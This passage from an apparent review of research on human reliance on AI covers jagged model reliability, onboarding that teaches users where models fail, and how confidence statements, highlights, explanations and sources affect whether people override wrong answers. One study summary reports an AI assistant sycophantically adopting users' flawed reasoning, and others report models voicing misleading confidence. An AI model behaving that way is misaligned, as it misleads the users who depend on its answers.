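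The reported comparison of average bids measures participants' overall willingness to use the tool. It does not show whether they had learned where the tool failed, which matters most to someone deciding when to override it. A person who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones should have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and these changes could cancel out in the average.

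Bids also changed much less than the tool's performance. A person who cared only about average winnings would bid half a dollar times the chance of success, so bids of $0.27 and $0.21 imply chances of 54% and 42%, while the tool had succeeded 90% and 50% of the time. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill or disliked the risk, which would help explain the low bids. Slow learning could also explain why the bids changed so little. Biswas and colleagues found in their experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions that people revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy at about half the rate implied by probability theory, even though they saw the right answer after every round.

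Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to uneven performance depend on whether it matches their expectations and how clearly they can see the pattern. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people rely on it comfortably because they know this. In the diagram experiment, both error patterns were easy to see. The researchers expect errors linked to something obscure, such as unusual characters in a label, to deter people more, but they have not tested this.

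### Why averages can mislead

Researchers often call an AI system's abilities "jagged" when it succeeds on one task and fails on another that looks similar or easier. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers an economic theory of how this affects users. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at points scattered randomly along it. Between two such points, it has to interpolate. At a distance a from one point and b from the other, its expected squared error is

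ab / (a + b).

The error is zero at the points themselves and greatest halfway between them. Over a whole gap, it averages one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans sag more. The average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the average length of the span under someone crossing it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A test that gave every gap equal weight would make the AI look more reliable than it is for a typical task. A test that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them would not have this problem.

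In the theory, using the AI has a payoff of 1 − (error / q), where q is smaller when mistakes matter more, and not using it has a payoff of zero. If q is 1, using the AI everywhere on this bridge has an average payoff of −0.13, so a user who cannot tell the spans apart should not use it at all. A user who can tell them apart can use the AI only on short spans and gain 0.67 on each of those tasks. Short spans make up a fifth of all tasks, so the average gain across all tasks is 0.13. An actionable warning is valuable in the same way because it lets people use a system that would otherwise be too risky.

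If the developer doubles the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. It is then worth using the AI everywhere, and knowing which spans are long no longer changes the decision. But the long spans still make up 80% of the distance. If users begin to use the AI for work in which mistakes matter twice as much, their position is the same as before the supports were added. Better models can therefore make warnings unnecessary for some uses while people move on to other uses that need them.

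Gans's theory gives a reason why people may be slow to learn from experience where an AI is reliable. It shows that this learning takes longer when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. The theory doesn't estimate how jagged any real system is, and its assumptions are mainly there to keep the mathematics simple.

### Simple tasks that current models fail

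*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that measures how sharply reliability changes between near-identical questions. Its tasks are elementary, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each containing four slight variations on the same task. During development, at least one model had to fail each prompt, and at least three of four people had to solve the original version in each family.

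The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers estimated that these five would succeed on all four prompts in a family, four times each, in only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. The best was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on single attempts but succeeded on every attempt in only 63.0% of families.

A user could predict some of these errors from the type of task. About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. That means 12% to 16% of answers to prompts with images were wrong across all the models, compared with at most 6% for prompts without them. A warning about images would therefore cover the riskier prompts, but most answers to them would be right, even on prompts chosen because models fail them.

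Predicting errors within a family is much harder. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four prompts. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems. These errors are not random, since many models make them on the same prompt, but they look random to a user who cannot see how that prompt differs from its near-copies.

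Asking the model again may not reveal the error either. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts and 97.5% on all four, so nearly all its errors recurred on repeated attempts. Other models were less consistent. On average, about half of the shortfall in whole-family scores came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes. Asking a different model also has limits, because models tend to fail on the same prompts.

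People's sense of difficulty was a poor guide to these errors. Across 19 types of task, models tended to do worse on the types that people found easier (a correlation of −0.64). Logical deduction was the hardest type for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest for people and the hardest for models. The researchers had written every task to make models fail, so the mismatch is probably smaller in ordinary use.

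Even on these tasks, replacing the best model's answers with a person's would usually be a mistake. People working without tools were right about 90.8% of the original prompts, and that figure is generous because the researchers had removed the tasks that people found hardest. GPT-6.2 Astra was right about 97.8% of all the prompts. Checking the model's answer makes more sense, since a typical image task took people about a minute. The person checking would have to actually recount, because in about 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

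## Can people be taught where a model fails?

People who have to discover a model's weak spots for themselves learn by making mistakes. In the Marvin game, one worker lost money for about 45 rounds before settling on the right pattern. Onboarding is meant to spare people these mistakes by teaching them, before they use an AI system, where it does well and badly. Its designers have to choose which weaknesses to teach and describe them in words that people can apply. People then have to act on the lesson later, when they are looking at a plausible answer.

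Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had trainees write their own guidelines on when to defer to an AI. They assumed that people judge a new case by the most similar example they remember, and used this assumption to pick a small set of teaching examples. The trainees were crowd workers who answered questions that required combining several facts, with help from a simulated AI.

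Half of the trained workers (25 of 50) wrote accurate guidelines, and some of those workers didn't follow them. Workers who drew the right lessons did better at the task, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Overall, the trained and untrained groups had nearly equal scores. In the test, workers chose whether to defer to the AI without seeing its answer, whereas a chatbot user can usually see it.

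### How IntegrAI finds and teaches lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to produce the lessons automatically in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their procedure, IntegrAI, has four steps.

The first step is to record how untrained people use the AI. In one task, 25 people judged whether blurred pictures of roads contained a traffic light, first alone and then with the AI. The researchers counted each press of a "Use AI Answer" button as reliance. They then trained statistical models on the records for 400 pictures to estimate what people would have done with the remaining pictures.

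In the second step, an algorithm searches for groups of cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should rely on it. It converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures or questions. A region consists of all the cases within some distance of a central point, together with one piece of advice: use the AI's answer or ignore it. The algorithm looks for the region N with the largest gain:

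gain(N) = Σ [loss from people's usual behaviour − loss from following the advice]

The sum includes every case in the region. Suppose people usually accept the AI's answers about 100 pictures of highways at night and get 40 wrong, but would get only 15 wrong if they ignored the AI. The gain from teaching them to ignore it is 25 fewer errors. If they already ignored it, the gain would be zero however often the AI was wrong. After finding one region, the algorithm assumes people will follow the advice for it and searches for the next.

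In the researchers' tests of the algorithm, each region had to contain between 1% and 10% of all cases, and the same advice had to be best for at least half of the cases in it. The second requirement is very weak because, with only two kinds of advice, one is always best for at least half of any group. A region can therefore qualify even if its advice is best for barely more than half of its cases.

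The third step is to describe each region in words. A language model (GPT-3.5-turbo in this study) reads short captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside it, then writes a summary. The algorithm finds two counterexamples: the outside case that fits the summary best and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model revises the summary using these as well, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's example, the region contains pictures of highways at night with no cars. The first summary omitted the lack of cars, because captions don't mention cars that are absent. After the model was given a busy city street as a counterexample, the summary improved, and by the second revision it described a "clear and uncongested highway during the night".

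In the last step, teaching, trainees practise the task and read a card about the AI, which includes its average accuracy and the kinds of case where it does unusually well or badly. Each lesson then starts with a case from one region. The trainee answers it after seeing the AI's answer, and learns whether each was right. They then see the description of the region, the advice, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and more examples. Trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong.

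### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on two tasks. In the traffic-light task, about 50 people in each condition judged 20 pictures with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, people answered 15 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. During the test itself, some participants saw a region's description and its advice whenever a case fell in that region.

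| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

In the traffic-light task, onboarding raised people's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without onboarding (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who had onboarding also scored higher with the AI than either the AI or people working alone, which teams of people and AI often fail to do. They were faster too, taking 5.9 seconds per picture instead of 7.8.

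On MMLU, onboarding made no difference. People who saw recommendations without onboarding scored about five points lower than people who used the AI with neither, and took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call this negative effect weakly significant, but its p-value after correction was 0.101, so it could well be due to chance.

They suggest that the training failed on MMLU because the AI was much more accurate than the participants and because its explanations were convincing. The first reason makes sense, since a person who gets 47% of questions wrong alone should override GPT-3.5 only on kinds of question that it gets wrong even more often. There may have been few of these, even among its weak subjects. On traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so people had more to gain from knowing where each was better.

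Everyone, including the untrained groups, read the card, which had a short list of the AI's strong and weak areas. The experiments therefore compared a written warning with the same warning plus lessons. On MMLU, the warning alone may have given people most of the information they could use.

It is also unclear which part of the training helped with traffic lights. Another group practised and received feedback but saw no descriptions or advice, and a different algorithm chose their examples. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no training. The researchers take this as evidence that the full training did more than make people familiar with the task. But the full training beat the simpler version by only 2.2 points, with a margin of error of almost four points, so the descriptions may have added nothing.

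### Descriptions that nobody could apply

One screen in the paper shows how advice to ignore the AI can go wrong. The question is what a child is likely to inherit from his father, and the options are a tooth gap, a favourite colour, a sense of fun and a liking for dogs. GPT-3.5 chose the tooth gap and explained that genes determine physical traits. The screen also displayed advice to ignore this sensible answer, because the AI is often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics".

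No reader could use that description to sort questions, because it lists four unrelated subjects and then leaves the list open with "such as". During the test, software could be used to identify which questions belonged to the region. A person working from memory would have to judge this unaided, and could reasonably conclude that the lesson covered every question or none. Someone who followed the advice here would have given up a right answer.

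Other descriptions from the same study were much clearer, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience". A reader can recognise such a question at a glance.

The traffic-light descriptions were mostly vague. One covered city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any picture taken from a car. Seven of the ten also mentioned traffic lights in the pictures. Participants had to decide whether a blurred picture contained a traffic light, so they could not use the presence of a light to recognise the region without first answering the question.

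Yet traffic lights were the task where training helped. People may have learned from the galleries of pictures, or from seeing that the AI was right more often than they had assumed. They used its answers more after training, pressing "Use AI Answer" for 25.5% of pictures after onboarding, compared with 16.5% without onboarding.

The researchers' tests of the algorithm give more reason to doubt that its regions and descriptions explain the result. They simulated an AI and a person with known strengths and weaknesses, and scored how well IntegrAI recovered the groups, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.41 on exam questions but only 0.06 on road pictures. In another test, the algorithm described sets of pictures that all contained the same object, such as an apple. Its descriptions were about as similar to the object's name with no rounds of counterexamples (67 out of 100)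 as with ten (68). Including some pictures from outside the set at the start helped slightly more. Without them, for example, the algorithm described the apples as "fruit".

Some of the vagueness was avoidable, because the user studies used an early prompt for the language model. Mozannar and colleagues have since recommended a prompt that limits summaries to 20 words and asks for wording that lets a person tell which cases the summary covers.

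### Can software find the right patterns?

Stringham and colleagues tried to explain why the training had failed on MMLU. They found failure patterns among the subjects and teaching standards in their data, then tested whether automatic methods could recover those patterns. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings were close to a human judge's. A method's score was its best rating for each known pattern, averaged across the patterns.

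The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model got wrong and ask what they had in common. The table compares this method with IntegrAI.

| Model and questions | Known patterns | Simple prompting | IntegrAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school mathematics | 5 | 3.67 | 3.13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school mathematics | 7 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
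| Claude 3 Opus, school mathematics | 4 | 3.92 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school mathematics | 7 | 3.66 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.40 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.67 |

Simple prompting scored fairly close to 4 in most cases, while IntegrAI scored 3.25 at best, in a version that also included the model's written reasoning. For example, for errors in multiplying and dividing fractions, a description that scored 4 mentioned "a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division". One that scored 2 pointed to fraction problems with "especially addition and subtraction", which would make people wary of the wrong kind of problem.

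The ranking was not consistent, though. Simple prompting did no better than IntegrAI on GPT-4o's errors and slightly worse on Claude 3 Sonnet's. A third method, which merges neighbouring clusters of errors, had the highest score on MMLU mathematics (4.53) but one of the lowest on MMLU health (1.67). A fourth, which contrasts wrong answers with right ones, mostly scored lower than simple prompting.

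The scores also measure only whether a method finds the known patterns. A method that added several false warnings to the true ones would score just as well, even though the false warnings would lead readers to override correct answers. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to judge a method's full list of warnings.

They conclude that poor descriptions may explain why the MMLU training failed. They could have tested this by training one group with IntegrAI's descriptions and another with better ones, but their user study instead reused the MMLU descriptions from 2023 and changed how they measured success.

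### Teaching people to foresee errors

In that study, 20 participants read 20 MMLU questions and recorded whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions through practice with feedback and responded to the same questions again. They never had to answer the questions themselves. After training, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating where the AI would fail. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a conventionally large effect, and was statistically significant (p = 0.0009).

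The results varied greatly by subject. These are some of the largest changes:

| Subject | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named almost all the subjects that improved and none of those that got worse. Participants seem to have applied the lessons to those unnamed subjects too. After learning that the AI was good at sociology, for instance, they expected it to fail on only three of the moral questions, down from 16. In machine learning and statistics, by contrast, some participants apparently applied a warning about mathematics and stopped trusting the AI on questions it could answer. A description therefore needs to include its limits, for example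 "sociology, but not questions about right and wrong".

The study has no control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who may have tried harder than strangers would. The researchers first tried to recruit crowd workers, but some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. Participants without a graduate background in computer science improved more, by 20 points compared with 11.

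Part of the improvement also seems to come from how the answers were scored. Five questions matched none of the descriptions, and participants got credit for recognising this. Their score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, but before training they had no descriptions to compare the questions with. If the five were among the 20 questions in each round, as the reported total of 800 responses suggests, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points, which is roughly the size of the whole improvement.

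This result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier diagnosis that the 2023 descriptions were too poor to teach anything, because participants improved after learning them. If they did learn from the descriptions, poor descriptions can't be the whole reason training failed to raise team accuracy on MMLU. Both explanations could be partly true, since some descriptions were clear and others were not.

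### Team accuracy or foreseeing failure?

Stringham and colleagues argue that team accuracy is the wrong way to judge this kind of training, because it mixes knowledge of the AI with ability at the task. A person who rightly avoids the AI but cannot answer the question alone counts as a failure. They also describe a user who knows the AI is likely to be wrong but defers to it anyway because they lack confidence in their own answer.

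Such a user may be making the best choice available. Suppose the AI gets 40% of statistics questions wrong and the user would get 50% wrong. The user should still accept the AI's answers after learning its error rate, so team accuracy on these questions stays at 60% no matter how well the user can now predict failures.

A more serious problem in this example is that measuring whether people foresee failure can reward a decision that makes them less accurate. With an error rate of 40%, statistics would count as a failure pattern, and "I would not use the AI" would be scored as the right response. But if a user acted on that response, their accuracy would fall from 60% to 50%.

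But if the user can look up the answer in a textbook, and would then be wrong only 15% of the time, the same knowledge raises accuracy from 60% to 85%. An experiment that lets participants choose only between the AI's answer and their own would miss this benefit. The 2023 MMLU study had this design, and its participants were much less accurate alone than the AI. Its null result shows that onboarding did not help people who had no better source than the AI, not that people cannot learn where a language model fails.

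Neither measure shows whether people who have learned the lesson will apply it under realistic conditions. They predict failure from the question alone, without seeing a fluent answer that might persuade them otherwise. In the 2022 experiment, some people did not follow even accurate guidelines they had written themselves. A better experiment would give participants a reliable but slower alternative, such as a reference book, and record whether they expected the AI to fail, whether they used the alternative, and whether the final answer was right.

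### Training with newer models

Most of the recent training experiments teach general skills instead of a list of the model's measured failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

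Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases, or about 28 points on the three with errors if the errors affected only those cases. Twenty hours of general training did not stop wrong advice from lowering the doctors' scores. The training may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The planted errors may also have followed no pattern that training could teach.

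*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a narrower lesson. The study included 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained why language models can give wrong or incomplete answers. Pupils then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the reply, and revising the prompt or asking a follow-up question. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked important information.

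Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's replies were correct also varied more with the quality of the prompt. Their final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

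These pupils learned to check for a condition before seeing any answer (missing information) and what to do about it, which are the main parts of an actionable warning. Knowing what to do matters because pupils in the other group tended to get worse answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own, while workshop pupils did not. Still, it is uncertain whether the workshop helped pupils tell good prompts from incomplete ones (d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28, p = 0.150). School timetables determined which classes attended, so the two groups may also have differed in scientific ability. Puppart and Aru (2025), whom Clerc and colleagues cite, found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

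*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to teaching people about a particular failure. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training in either general prompting or prompting to avoid sycophancy. People whose own rankings were poor received poorer advice, because the assistant tended to adopt their reasoning instead of correcting it. Training made the assistant less likely to copy wrong rankings and improved its advice, but did not eliminate the problem. Users can prevent some errors of this kind by changing what they tell the AI, for example by asking for its ranking before revealing their own.

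Practice with feedback becomes harder to arrange as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of the prompts that Kelly and colleagues had selected because at least one model failed them. A trainee who practised on 20 of these prompts at random would have about a 64% chance of seeing no errors. A trainer would have to pick out the failures, which could make the model look much less reliable than it is. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had seen more errors were less willing to use the tool, wherever those errors occurred. A trainer who selects failures would therefore need to tell people how rare they are, and include enough successes to show when they can accept the model's answer.

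## Do confidence statements and explanations help people override wrong answers?

Even well-trained users have to recognise a wrong answer when they see one. To help them, designers attach signals to individual answers, such as the phrase "I'm not sure", a coloured highlight, an explanation, a link to a source or a flag on an unusual case. A signal helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers and users can see or check the difference.

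Suppose the readmission classifier, which is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, labels some predictions "low confidence". If the label appears on 60 of the wrong predictions and 180 of the 900 right ones, the error rate is 25% among labelled predictions and about 5% among the rest. A doctor who is wrong about 20% of patients can cut errors from 100 to 88 by overriding only the labelled predictions. If the same 240 labels were assigned at random, the error rate would be 10% with or without a label, and overriding the labelled predictions would raise errors to 124.

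An explanation can help the doctor spot a wrong prediction if it contains something the doctor can check, such as a claim that the patient lives alone when the doctor has just met the patient's husband. Merely having an explanation doesn't help if the classifier produces an equally fluent one for every prediction.

### Statements of doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested statements of doubt on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional search assistant. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could also search the web.

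| Group | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Assistant, first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Assistant, impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt lowered agreement with the assistant from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised overall accuracy by about nine percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not significant. An exploratory analysis of right and wrong answers separately suggests that people who saw first-person doubt rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

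But the researchers had placed the doubt at random, so people could not use it to tell which answers were wrong. It probably helped by prompting them to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not.

Doubt looks less helpful when answers are compared within that group. It raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the assistant was wrong, but lowered it by three or four points, to 89.2%, when the assistant was right. Overall accuracy was almost the same with doubt (75.7%) as without it (73.6%). When wrong answers were stated plainly, the group also did better than people who never saw doubt. Seeing doubt in some answers may have made people more careful with all of them.

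If people always reacted to doubt in this way, expressing it would improve their accuracy only on sets of answers where at least a quarter to a third were wrong. If a model that is right 90% of the time expressed doubt at random, it would cause more errors than it prevented. It therefore matters whether models express doubt about the answers they get wrong. The research that Kim and colleagues review, mostly from 2022 to 2024, found that language models were often overconfident and that their hedging phrases were a poor guide to accuracy.

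The wording of a confidence statement also affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The two middle phrases mean almost the same thing. The rate for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, was 68%, the same as for "I'm fairly sure it's". If a model said "I'm not sure" about answers that were right 70% of the time, people who reacted like this would reject many correct answers. Percentages are more precise, but Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret them.

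### Highlighting uncertain words

A highlight can point to the part of an answer that needs checking, whereas a statement of doubt covers the whole answer. Language models calculate a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) they produce, so a designer can highlight the improbable ones with little extra computation. But an improbable token is not necessarily wrong. The name of a new variable in a program may be improbable because many other names would do as well. A false statement can also consist entirely of probable words, in which case nothing in it would be highlighted.

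*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with highlighting the code that programmers were likely to change. Thirty programmers each worked on three short tasks, with up to ten minutes per task. Every task came with a faulty draft by Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. To find the likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers repair each draft, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The two methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

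| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the tokens likely to be edited were highlighted than when improbable tokens were, and they added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Programmers changed 65% of the tokens likely to be edited when these were highlighted, compared with 47% when they were not. For improbable tokens, the figures were 26% with highlighting and 23% without.

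This test favoured the better method, because the highlights came from people who had already repaired the same drafts, whereas a real tool would have to predict edits to new code. Even so, participants on average rated the highlights neutral for usefulness. The highlights only marked where to look, and one participant complained of not knowing whether to delete the highlighted code, add something or rewrite the whole line.

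Highlights could also encourage people to stop too soon. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character made the code pass every test but left a rare case broken. Three of nine programmers who saw that highlight made this mistake, similar to the numbers without it, but they submitted their code sooner.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), the 400-person experiment that tested a persistent disclaimer, also tested highlighting improbable words in ordinary prose. Participants answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. Some saw the advice with improbable words in red or pink. Others saw the reasoning without its conclusion, so they had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

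The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column gives discrimination, calculated from the other two.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| With improbable words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Without its conclusion | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

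Highlighting led people to reject significantly more wrong advice, but they also seemed to reject more right advice, so they were barely better at telling the two apart. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice.

The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04), although it contained no information about the particular answer. This result is tentative because it comes from just two questions and did not recur in the jar task, where no version significantly improved the ratio. In that task, 91% of people moved their estimate toward good advice when it was given plainly, but only 67% did when it left out the conclusion, perhaps because they had to finish the calculation themselves.

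### Explanations that people can check

Many explanations describe how a model reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that most influenced it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such explanations rarely improve decisions. The paper claims that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant.

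Their main example is an AI system that says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the system also draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes in which the drawn route fails, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. A valid route proves that the answer "yes" is right, but an invalid one does not prove that no other route exists.

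In the earlier hospital example, a 30-minute check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 5%. An explanation that cuts the check to three minutes lowers that threshold to 0.5%. Explanations that speed up checking could therefore remain useful even when a model is rarely wrong.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The combination did not do so in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three are ambiguous because people did just as well with the AI's answers and confidence scores but no explanations. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were public. A stronger test would vary only how easy an explanation is to check.

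Many important predictions cannot be checked this way. For example, a doctor cannot be sure whether a patient will be readmitted, even with a list of the factors behind the model's prediction. If the list matches the doctor's own view, it may just make the doctor more confident. If it looks odd, the doctor may find a reason to excuse it. The doctor can still use the list to catch a clear mistake, such as a prediction that relies on a diagnosis the patient does not have.

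Explanations of medical images often have the same weakness. They typically highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced the prediction. A doctor can see whether the model used a relevant area, but not whether it interpreted that area correctly. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding image explanations brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further improvement. Jabbour and colleagues found in JAMA in 2023 that image explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model.

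### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. These explanations give reasons why the answer might be true, but they may have little to do with how the model produced the answer. In a later experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The experiment varied whether the assistant's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

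| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

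Sources alone were best at reducing overreliance, but that does not make them the best choice for an accurate model. If people reacted in the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 74% of the time with explanations and sources and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would be better only if the assistant was wrong more than about 43% of the time. (Someone who simply accepted every answer from the 90% accurate assistant would do better than either group.)

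Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that false or irrelevant ones could make overreliance worse.

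Some explanations contained evidence against their own answers. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Contradictions like this appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. In this small set, a reader who overrode every self-contradictory answer would have caught a quarter of the wrong answers without rejecting any right ones.

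People used contradictions as a sign of error, but not very well. They agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted them, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Readers could check for a contradiction by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph, which required no expertise. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but they did not test this.

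### Evidence for and against

An explanation that supports only one answer does little to help the reader find a better one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested an alternative called evaluative AI, which presents arguments for and against several options without recommending one. On a simulated social network, 450 participants in Germany had to report illegal posts under the correct provision of German law. One group worked without AI, another saw a single highlighted provision with a reason for choosing it, and a third saw arguments for and against different provisions.

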